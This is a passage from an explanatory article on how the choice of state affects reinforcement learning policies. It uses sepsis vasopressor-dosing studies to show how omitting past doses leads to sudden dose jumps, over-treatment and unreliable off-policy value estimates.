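# State representation and history dependence in safe reinforcement learning

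## States, histories and memoryless policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback to make a series of decisions. Each decision affects what the program faces next, so a choice that gets good feedback now may do harm later. Researchers use it to control robots, run heating and cooling in buildings and, with recorded hospital data, suggest drug doses.

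*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, includes an example that illustrates the basic terms, an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The *state* is the list of quantities a decision is based on, here only whether the battery is high or low. An *action* is one of the things the robot can do: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each step, one for every can and minus three if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The *value function* gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under a given policy. *Q-learning* is an algorithm that estimates such a total, Q(s, a),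 for each action a in each state s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The state must include every aspect of the past that affects the future, and a state that does so has the *Markov property*.

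### The Markov property depends on the chosen state

At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, a blood pressure reading or a row of sensor values. The *history* is every observation and action so far. A *state* is a summary of the history, s = f(h), where the designers choose f. The summary has the Markov property if all histories that give the same state also give the same probabilities for what comes next, whatever the action.

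When a camera measures the height of a ball in the air, a ball at two metres could be rising or falling, so the height alone does not determine where it will be in the next frame. Adding the previous height to the state distinguishes the two cases. The ball's physics is the same under both state representations.

Whether a hospital ward or a motorway is Markov depends on what the state contains. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that one can always make a process Markov by expanding the state, if necessary to the entire past. In practice, the entire past is a poor state because it grows at every step and never repeats, so a learner cannot pool its experience of similar situations.

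When the observation leaves out a relevant part of the situation, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The best policy then depends in general on the full history, or equivalently on the probability of each hidden situation given that history. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". Many designers settle for a *memoryless policy*, one that depends only on the current state as they have defined it. A policy that uses a short window of past observations therefore becomes memoryless once the window is part of the state, as van Zuijlen and Antunes point out in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025).

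*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example of how much a memoryless policy can lose. There are two situations, which produce the same observation, and two actions, A and B. In the first situation, B earns a reward of R and leads to the second, where A earns R and leads back to the first. In either situation, the other action loses R and leaves the situation unchanged.

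A policy that could tell the two states apart would earn R at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9. A deterministic memoryless policy has to choose the same action every time, so at best it earns R once and loses R at every later step, for a total of −8. Tossing a coin at every step does better, with an expected total of 0. Alternating between A and B earns at least 8, because only the first action can be wrong, and it requires the policy to remember only its last action.

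Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce the return by an arbitrarily large amount. Increasing R makes the reduction arbitrarily large, but this only changes the scale. It is more telling that a large gain becomes a large loss whatever the value of R, provided γ is above one half.

The 1994 example proves that the loss from using a memoryless policy can be severe, but the loss is often smaller in practice. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although Q-learning often performs poorly in them. van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a large benchmark in which a method for computing memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value in 60% of the problems. However, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem.

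### Ways of adding the past

*State augmentation* means adding a quantity from the past to the state. Designers may pick the quantity by hand, for example the last action, the time since the last dose, or the harm done so far. This keeps the state short and easy to inspect, but it works only if the designers know which past information matters.

They may instead stack the last few observations, which requires less insight. With images, this is usually called frame stacking. Murphy points out that stacking loses anything that happened before the earliest observation in the stack. A third option is a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a set of internal numbers from step to step and updates them with each new observation. Training determines what those numbers retain, so the memory can in principle reach back to the start, but the designer has no written list of what it holds. If a safety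 rule depends on the last dose, a designer can check that a hand-picked list includes it, but cannot check a recurrent network in the same way.

Memory can help even when the designers have specified a complete state. Patil, Mahajan and Precup, in *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*, start from the folklore that methods with memory outperform those without. The proposed explanation is approximation: a policy usually acts on features (measured or computed aspects of the situation) rather than directly on the full state, and coarse features can omit part of the state that the designers supplied.

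### Why a past quantity may belong in the state

There are three reasons to record something about the past. It may affect what happens next, the reward or a safety rule may refer to it, or the person who produced the training data may have used it.

In the textbook case, history affects what happens next, and delayed actions are a clear example. Suppose that every action takes effect m steps after the policy issues it. The current reading then does not determine the next one, because m actions are still pending. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the standard remedy, which is to add those m actions to the state.

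A quantity that doesn't affect what happens next may still need to be in the state if the reward depends on it. For example, joint angles and speeds may be enough to predict a robot's next movement. But *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) encourages smooth commands with a reward that shrinks exponentially with the difference between a joint's current command and its previous one. The same command in the same situation then earns different rewards depending on the previous command, so a state without that previous command doesn't determine the reward. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this by including the last three actions in the state. These are the past actions needed to compute their penalty, which applies to a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}, a measure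 of how abruptly the commands change.

A safety rule can depend on more of the history than the reward does. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) constrains the probability that a system stays within its limits over an entire run. The current position doesn't show whether the system broke a limit earlier, but an extra entry in the state can record this if it equals 1 until the system first breaks a limit and 0 from then on. A cap on total cost requires a running total instead, which *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds to the state.

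The remaining reason is that the data may omit what the recorded decisions depended on. For example, a nurse might always give a daily injection in the arm that did not get the last one. A program that learns to copy the nurse from records that omit which arm was used last will find a fifty-fifty split between the arms. It will then pick the same arm twice in a row half of the time, which the nurse never does.

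The damage is worse if the missing quantity also affects the outcome. Suppose that two equally large groups of patients have the same blood pressure this morning, but one group got worse overnight. A drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 60% among those who got worse and from 85% to 95% among the rest. Doctors who have read the overnight notes give the drug to 90% of the patients who got worse and 10% of the others. In a record that holds only this morning's pressure, 63.5% of treated patients survive, against 81.5% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to reduce survival even though it raises it in both groups.

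Singh and colleagues derived a general result that explains this. With a complete state, Q-learning arrives at the same values whatever policy produced its data, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state. When an observation can correspond to several hidden situations, the values depend on that policy, because they weight each situation by how often it accompanied that observation and action in the data. The learner that Singh and colleagues studied gathered its own data, but a learner trained on hospital records inherits weights that result from the decisions of doctors who had seen more than the records show.

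### A limit on how fast a dose may change

*Safe reinforcement learning* adds a constraint to reward maximisation. In the usual formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the aim as maximising E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ, where τ is a whole run, R and C are its total reward and total cost, E is the average over runs and κ is the limit on average cost. *SGPC* (2026) sets up the same problem with discounted sums.

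A constraint on average cost does not rule out individual accidents. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature. A policy that occasionally exceeds the maximum can still satisfy the constraint if its average cost over many runs stays below the threshold.

A *rate limit* is stricter because it applies at every step. No action may differ from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. It is also one of the simplest safety rules that depend on the past, so it is a good example of what happens when the state omits relevant history.

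Suppose a patient's blood pressure alternates between 64 and 66, and a rule gives a dose of 0.786 below 65 and nothing otherwise. The dose jumps by 0.786 each time the pressure crosses 65, although the pressure moves by only 2. A policy learned from sepsis records, which the next section discusses, jumped between doses in much the same way. Now suppose the dose has a rate limit of 0.3.

A memoryless policy has no access to the last dose, but it computed that dose from the last state. To satisfy the rate limit, it must therefore give doses within 0.3 of each other in any two states that can follow one another. The doses at 64 and 66 can differ by at most 0.3, whereas the sharp rule's doses differ by 0.786. So the policy must give too little at 64, too much at 66, or some of each, and the two errors add up to at least 0.486.

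If the state includes the last dose, the policy can aim for the same target as the sharp rule while changing the dose by at most 0.3 at a time. The table shows three policies over a period in which the pressure drops to 64, stays there for three readings and then recovers. The memoryless policy shown is the version that gives no dose at a pressure of 66.

| Blood pressure | Sharp rule | Memoryless, within the limit | Last dose in the state |
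|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.786 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.786 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.786 | 0.3 | 0.786 |
| 66 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| 66 | 0 | 0 | 0.186 |
| 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the pressure alternates strictly, the two policies that stay within the limit give the same doses, 0.3 at 64 and 0 at 66. When the pressure stays low, the memoryless policy remains at 0.3 however long the patient needs more, whereas the other policy raises the dose from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.786. This second policy is also slow to withdraw the drug afterwards, but the limit causes that delay, so no choice of state can remove it.

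A memoryless policy can still reach the full dose if it spreads its response over a wider range of pressures. Suppose the pressure can move by up to 2 between readings. Two dose changes of 0.3 add up to only 0.6, which is less than the full dose, and the pressure can move by 4 in that time. A pressure that gets the full dose must therefore be more than 4 away from any pressure that gets none. The sharp threshold at 65 becomes a broad slope, and patients whose pressure falls on the slope get partial doses that the original rule never gives.

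If the state omits the last dose, a memoryless policy can still dose smoothly, but only by responding less strongly to changes in the patient's condition. At the extreme, a constant dose is perfectly smooth but does not respond to the patient at all.

Designers sometimes put a limiter between the policy and the pump instead. The limiter stores the last dose, so the policy and limiter together act as a policy with the last dose in its state. But if the learning algorithm does not receive that dose, the same reading and request can lead to different doses at different times, so the state the learner observes does not have the Markov property.

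Another way is to build smoothness into the policy itself. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) trains a policy to give similar actions in all the states that could have followed the same previous state, and adds a penalty on changes over time. The first part resembles the condition on the memoryless doctor's rule above, but it compares possible successors with each other and encourages similar actions during training without setting a hard limit.

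Penalizing jerky actions can lower reward even when the state includes past actions. In a simulated running robot, the strongest penalty that Ahmed and colleagues tried cut their measure of jerkiness by 79%, but the average reward fell by almost a third, from 1,052 to 725, a larger loss than their description of it as modest suggests. In a simulated lunar lander, the average reward rose from 204 to 230, though the results of the five training runs varied by more than that difference. These experiments did not test the same penalty without past actions in the state, so they show how the penalty affects reward but not how omitting past actions would change that effect.

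*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) did make that comparison, for a reward that favours simple, repetitive sequences of actions. A policy without past actions in its state cannot fully predict such a reward. Yet adding a recurrent network that summarised the past actions changed the learned policies only slightly in the three tasks reported. A memoryless policy may easily satisfy a mild preference for regular behaviour, but it has much less room for error when a hard limit lies next to a sharp treatment threshold, as in the dose example.

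## Sudden vasopressor dose changes in a sepsis treatment policy

The dose of 0.786 in the example above comes from research on sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In severe cases, blood pressure falls so low that organs fail. Doctors give antibiotics, intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The usual first-choice vasopressor is norepinephrine, which a pump delivers continuously. Doctors measure its dose in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and 0.786 is a high dose.

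The concentration of norepinephrine in the body falls by half in seconds or minutes (its half-life). With a half-life of two minutes, about 3% of the drug would be left ten minutes after the pump stopped, so the body does very little to smooth out a change in dose. A sharp reduction can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm, so clinicians raise and lower vasopressor doses gradually. Fluids have a half-life of hours, so changes in them take much longer to act.

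In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) checked whether a policy learned from hospital records would avoid sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In 35% of test patients, the policy's recommendations jumped at least once between no vasopressor and the highest dose level, compared with 2.6% of patients under their actual doctors. After two changes to the method, the policy's rate fell to 7.87%.

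### Learning doses from hospital records

Jia and colleagues tested a policy learned through *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses recorded decisions instead of trying actions in the world. The best-known system of this kind for sepsis is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital.

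Komorowski and colleagues used 48 variables for each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors received, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted the readings into 750 groups, and each group became a state. An action was a choice of total fluid and highest vasopressor dose for a four-hour period, with five levels of each, making 25 actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers counted how often each state followed each state-action pair, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward under those frequencies.

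As a precaution, they allowed only actions that clinicians had chosen fairly often in the same state. This doesn't prevent sudden dose changes, because giving no vasopressor may be common in one state and a high dose common in the next, even if clinicians hardly ever go straight from one to the other.

A year earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had replaced groups of patients with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes the patient's measurements as input and estimates Q(s, a) for each of the 25 actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring each estimate closer to the Q-learning target. A single network tends to overestimate the value of the best next action, so the paper uses a version in which one network picks that action and an older copy of the network estimates its value.

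Their reward has a small part at every step and a large part at the end. The small part uses the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail, and lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen:

r = −0.025 · [SOFA unchanged and above zero] − 0.125 · (change in SOFA) − 2 · tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2. At the end, the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death.

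This reward doesn't depend on how much the dose changed, so it doesn't penalize a jump in itself. The published list of 48 features includes fluid output, ventilation and the time step number, but not fluid input or any past or current vasopressor dose.

Leaving out the dose also makes the other features ambiguous. One patient may have normal blood pressure without any drug, while another may have the same pressure only because the pump is running at 0.786. A dose of zero is harmless for the first patient and dangerous for the second. The SOFA score partly reflects the vasopressor dose because its cardiovascular component rises with it, but the score cannot distinguish a moderate dose from a very high one.

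### How often the learned policy jumped

Jia and colleagues retrained this network with a few changes. They counted deaths within 90 days rather than deaths in hospital, because some patients go home when they are unlikely to survive. They also removed the time step from the features, which left 47. They reasoned that doctors would not stop treatment just because it had gone on for a long time.

The five vasopressor levels were as follows. A recommendation stands for the median dose of its level.

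| Level | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no drug | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

Doctors usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0. For each of the 2,160 test patients, Jia and colleagues found the largest dose change between consecutive four-hour steps, once for the doses the doctors gave and once for the doses the policy recommended. The largest possible change is 0.786, between level 0 and level 4.

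They then made two alterations. They added a feature to the state, the "relative dose change" compared with the previous vasopressor dose. And they added a penalty to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary error of the estimates. The second comes from Raghu and colleagues and discourages estimates outside the range from −20 to 20. The third term is new and depends on V_change, which is the recommended dose (that of the action with the highest Q) minus the dose in the previous step. This term is zero until the change exceeds 0.75. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

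| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The number of patients with a jump in dose fell by 77.5%, but it was still about three times the number under the clinicians' treatment. Some of the fall may have occurred because the modified policy recommended vasopressors much less often, which left fewer opportunities for a jump.

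The last row gives the expected total reward under each policy, estimated from the records. The original policy's advantage over the clinicians was 3.74 and the modified policy's was 0.91, so the changes removed about three quarters of the estimated benefit. Either abrupt dosing helps patients in ways the reward captures, or much of the original advantage was estimation error. Given how such estimates work, the second explanation seems more likely to me than it may look from the table.

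### What caused the improvement

Jia and colleagues tested the two alterations only together, so their results cannot show which one worked. There is good reason to doubt that the penalty helped. V_change depends on the network only through which action has the highest Q. A tiny change in the weights shifts all 25 estimates slightly but almost always leaves the same action with the highest Q, so V_change stays the same. The gradient of the third term is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent gets no signal from it about how to avoid jumps. With the doses in the table, the term is also small, either 0 or 0.036 before weighting.

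The implementation may differ from the printed formula. Jia and colleagues describe the term as penalising the Q-values themselves, which would have an effect, and their released code could be checked to confirm this. Subtracting the penalty from the reward would certainly work, because Q would then fall for any action that causes a jump in dose. The state would then have to include the previous dose, as with the robot rewards for smooth commands.

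If the penalty as printed had no effect, the new feature may explain the whole improvement. Jia and colleagues define this feature ambiguously, as the change between the current and the previous vasopressor dose. If "current" means the dose in the step for which the policy is choosing, the feature contains the doctor's decision. A value of +0.786 could only mean that the doctor had just gone from no drug to the highest level. The network could then partly copy the doctor, and its recommendations would become more like the clinicians' in how often doses jump and in vasopressor use. The recommendations did change in both ways, although a genuine improvement would look the same. On this reading, the feature also could not be calculated for a new patient until someone had chosen a dose.

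The feature could instead compare the last two doses before the decision. It would then not reveal the dose being chosen, but it wouldn't supply the last dose either. A change of zero fits both a patient who has never had the drug and one who has been on 0.786 all day. A policy with only this feature could not determine whether recommending no drug would be a sudden change.

Including the dose itself in the state would be enough, but the publications seem to conflict on whether it was included. Raghu and colleagues list no dose among their features. The later journal version of the York study lists fluids and vasopressors received among the original policy's 47 features, as in the AI Clinician. If that is right, the original policy had information about doses and still made sudden changes in 35% of patients, because the reward did not penalize them. The York result is therefore stronger evidence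 that a policy trained without regard for dose changes will make dangerous ones than that the missing feature alone caused them.

The measure misses some large dose changes. A move from level 1 to level 4 is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold of 0.75, so it incurs no penalty and doesn't count as a large jump. A policy could raise the dose from zero to 0.04, and then to 0.786 four hours later, without the table counting either change. Any increase to level 4 is a change of more than 0.5.

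The count of jumps could also be wrong because the policy never treated anyone. Jia and colleagues gave it the recorded states of patients whose doctors had chosen the doses, and compared its successive recommendations. Suppose a patient's pressure was low for eight hours and the doctors gave no vasopressor. The policy might recommend 0.786 at both steps, which counts as steady. If the patient had actually received 0.786, the pressure might have been normal at the second step, and a policy that did not take the dose as an input might then have stopped the drug. The count would miss that jump. It could also be too high, since some of the 756 patients might have stayed on a steady dose if the policy had treated them.

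The four-hour steps also make the comparison less precise. The records hold only the highest dose in each step, so a gradual increase over three hours appears as a sudden jump. Some of the 57 jumps under clinicians may have been gradual increases. A nurse could also carry out the policy's recommendation gradually, but the recommendation doesn't require it.

### The hazard analysis and the safety case

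*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) includes the same experiment in a wider safety analysis, which starts with how a hospital would use the policy. A doctor first proposes doses, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse administers the drugs. If the new feature does contain the current dose, the doctor's first proposal could supply it, but the recommendation would no longer be independent of the doctor.

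Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through this process with SHARD, a method derived from hazard studies in the chemical industry. At each step they asked what would happen if something was missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They found six hazards in giving vasopressors. Five concern a missing, unnecessary, wrong or delayed treatment. The sixth is a sudden change of dose, which, unlike the others, can only be recognised by comparing two consecutive doses.

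They listed 19 possible causes of this hazard. Some, such as a kinked line or a failed pump, have nothing to do with machine learning. Another is *automation bias*, where a doctor accepts a sharp change because a computer recommended it. Five concern the design of the policy. The first is that the features in the state are not sufficient to represent the patient's condition, and the others are a coarse reward, an unsuitable loss, poorly chosen training settings and unsuitable training data.

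Each of the five leads to a requirement. The state's features must be "sufficient to allow the control of sudden changes in recommended dose", and an overall requirement is that sudden changes be close to clinician practice. Jia and colleagues then built a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The added dose-change feature supports the claim that the state is adequate, and the count of 170 patients against 756 supports the claim about the policy's behaviour. Diagrams show how other safeguards, such as pump alarms and nurses who question an order, could keep a bad recommendation from reaching the patient.

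This work is most useful for tracing a clinical hazard back to a missing feature, which helps designers find which parts of the history belong in the state before training a policy. The conclusion is weaker. The overall requirement sets no numerical threshold, and Jia and colleagues consider it met although 8% of patients had a large dose jump under the modified policy, compared with 3% under clinicians. Their evidence for the requirement on the state is that they added a feature, but the experiment does not show what effect the feature had. The argument also covers only one of the six hazards in detail.

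The journal version of the study reports 60 patients with a large dose jump under clinicians, while the conference paper reports 57. This difference doesn't affect the result. The journal version also defines a large jump as more than 0.75 instead of exactly 0.786, but with the five median doses, both definitions cover the same jumps.

### Penalties for dangerous doses in the AI Clinician

Members of the York and Imperial College teams later examined the AI Clinician itself. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had pointed out that the system had no fixed rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four such decisions:

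- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when the blood pressure is very low
- giving the highest vasopressor dose when the pressure is already high
- giving no fluid when both the arterial and the central venous pressure are low
- giving the most fluid to a patient with normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid

They subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of these descriptions, then retrained the policy with Q-learning. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it changes the Q-values directly and avoids the gradient problem in the York formula.

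Clinicians made one of the four decisions 21,489 times in 984,269 recorded steps. The original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times. The retrained version's count is 12% below the clinicians' but less than 6% below the original system's, so the penalty had a modest effect. Some of the clinicians' decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may keep their blood pressure unusually high.

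None of the four rules limits the change between consecutive doses, and only the rule on accumulated fluid refers to the past. At a mean pressure of 70, which is neither very low nor high under these rules, a policy could alternate between no vasopressor and the highest dose every four hours without breaking any of them. A separate problem is that leaving past treatment out of the state can bias a policy towards giving too much treatment.

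### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

All these studies compare policies by their estimated value. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses sepsis to explain why this value is hard to estimate. It depends on what would happen if the policy were followed, but doctors made the decisions in the recorded data. Estimating a policy's value from data recorded under another policy is called *off-policy evaluation*.

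One method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. At each step, it multiplies the patient's weight by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. If the new policy always gives a single recommendation, one disagreement reduces the weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by treating the AI Clinician as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 actions the other 1%.

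The weights are still extreme. Suppose doctors choose the recorded action 20% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the weight by about 5 and each disagreement by about 0.002, so one disagreement cancels nearly four agreements. The estimate therefore depends on the few patients whose doctors did almost exactly what the policy would have done.

In a second database of 79,073 admissions, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for clinicians. With their discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with the full 18 steps of data contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, and a survivor with a shorter record contributes somewhat more. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that very few patients would die, in a database where 16.4% died in hospital. Better dosing of two treatments is unlikely to reduce deaths that much, so the estimate is probably much too high.

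The figures from Festor and colleagues are even harder to believe. They report a median of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for clinicians. If their scale was still +100 for survival and −100 for death, as the 30-point penalty suggests, clinicians lost about half of their patients and the AI Clinician would lose almost none. But in the 2018 data from the same Boston hospital, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The drop from 99.5 to 90 is therefore poor evidence of how much the safety penalty would worsen outcomes in practice. Festor and colleagues also note that the retrained policy's reward included penalties that the original's did not.

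Another method is to build a statistical model of how patients respond and calculate what would happen under the new policy. Jia and colleagues obtained 10.9 and 8.07 this way. Their figure of 7.16 for clinicians is the average discounted reward of the recorded decisions, so an error in the model can raise a learned policy's score more than the clinicians'. They give no margins of error. Raghu and colleagues combined a model with importance sampling, but the weights often fell to zero, which left them relying on the model alone. They warned that their estimates might not be reliable.

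Several of the studies also plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, and find that mortality is lowest where the two match. This is weaker support than it seems, because doctors in the York data gave no vasopressor 85% of the time, mostly when patients were less ill. Even a rule that never recommended the drug would match the doctors' decisions for those patients and differ for the sickest ones, so it would also appear to save lives.

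Later work has shown the problem more clearly but has not solved it. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms varied with the evaluation method and with how the researchers defined states and rewards, and random policies sometimes ranked above learned ones. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026) also reports widely varying estimates with overlapping confidence intervals.

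In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) trained a network similar to Raghu's and evaluated it with three methods. Its policy scored higher than the clinicians' under all three, by 9.18 to 8.60, 18.42 to 17.76 and 17.80 to 17.50. But the methods disagreed about the clinicians' own score, which more than doubled from the first method to the second. That difference is many times larger than any advantage of the learned policy.

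A high estimate can also hide a harmful pattern in the records. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines cases where doctors stop a vasopressor because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. The records show a very ill patient's dose falling to zero but don't label the change in the goal of treatment, so a policy trained on them may learn to reduce the drug as patients get worse. The paper proposes a test that artificially raises a patient's lactate and checks whether the recommended dose changes in the right direction. One model lowered the dose instead, a fault that the standard measure of prediction error had not revealed.

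The state also omits any decision earlier in the patient's history to stop trying to prolong life. Komorowski and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both tried to exclude patients for whom this decision had been made, but Festor and colleagues expect that some remained. Withdrawing treatment can look like a jump from the highest dose to none, so clinicians may have made a few of their jumps to end treatment.

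### Later attempts to limit dose changes

Researchers don't always remove sudden dose changes, even when they know about them. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) is a simulated environment for comparing algorithms, built from real sepsis records. Its description cites the York study and warns that choosing the best action from the current state alone may produce many sudden vasopressor changes. An algorithm can therefore do well in this environment with a policy that hospitals would not accept.

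Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared four-hour steps with steps of one, two and eight hours and found that finer steps did best overall. Finer steps would also make a count of dose jumps more meaningful, because they separate a gradual increase from an abrupt one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that policies trained on fixed steps adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies. Standard evaluation on records with the same fixed steps did not reveal this problem.

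Many offline methods keep a policy close to the actions that clinicians took. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* argues that this is not enough, because a series of individually familiar actions can still lead a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. Its method therefore constrains the resulting states as well. The same concern applies to the York count, which used only states that doctors' decisions had produced. But keeping states familiar limits the change in dose only if the state includes the last dose.

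Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, built a rate limit into the actions. Their policy changes the current norepinephrine dose in increments of 0.05, up to a maximum change of either 0.1 or 0.2. No recommendation can exceed this limit, and the policy can plan within it because they added the current dose to the state. This is more dependable than a penalty, which only discourages sudden changes.

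The limit applies only to norepinephrine. The policy also controls vasopressin, which it can only turn on or off. It recommended vasopressin in 12.4% of steps with the limit of 0.1 and in 97.3% with the limit of 0.2. Clinicians gave it in 38.8%. The two versions also differed slightly in a setting that discourages unusual actions, but such a large difference still suggests that the learned policy is unstable.

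Zou and colleagues report a "survival improvement probability" of 25.1% for the version with the limit of 0.2. This is the share of the policy's estimated values that exceed the clinicians' average, minus 50%, so it does not mean that 25% more patients would survive. They did not count dose jumps in the versions without a limit, so it is unclear how many the limit prevented.

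## Over-treatment when a sepsis policy ignores past doses

The York study counted jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose. A policy that never recommends a dose of zero cannot make such a jump, so it would score better than the clinicians on this measure however much it over-treated patients. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found that leaving past doses out of the state produced a policy that recommended a vasopressor at every time step.

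### The same network with and without past doses

Lu and colleagues divided the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 sepsis patients from the Boston database into one-hour steps. If a doctor gave a drug partway through an hour, the step ended at that moment and later measurements went into the next step. Otherwise, the state could have included the effects of the treatment the policy was supposed to choose.

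The policy came from a *dueling* deep Q-network, which estimates Q(s, a) in two parts, one for the patient's condition and one for the advantage of each treatment. There were again 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The reward at each step was the fall in the patient's predicted log-odds of dying within 30 days:

r = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′))

Here p is the predicted probability of death before the step, and p′ is the probability after it. A fall from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81.

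The state was a summary of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results so far, produced by a recurrent network called an LSTM. In the main version, the network's input also included the total fluid and total vasopressor the patient had received up to the previous step. The comparison version left out these two totals, so its state included the history of the patient's measurements but not of the treatment that had influenced them.

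The average recommended vasopressor dose was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high without past doses as with them, and the average fluid dose was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. The effect was even stronger when Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a GRU, a similar type of recurrent network. Without past doses, the GRU policy recommended the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time.

Adding past doses made the policy less extreme, but it still had other flaws and was not safe. Among the least ill patients, those with a SOFA score below 5, it was five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. It also rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors commonly used for them.

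### How the omission can make treatment look better

Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *confounding*, where something influences both a decision and its outcome. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and circulation. A patient who has already had a lot of either is therefore less likely to benefit from further treatment, and more likely to die with or without it. If doctors also hold back with such patients, then the patients in the records who weren't given more treatment will include many who were already in danger.

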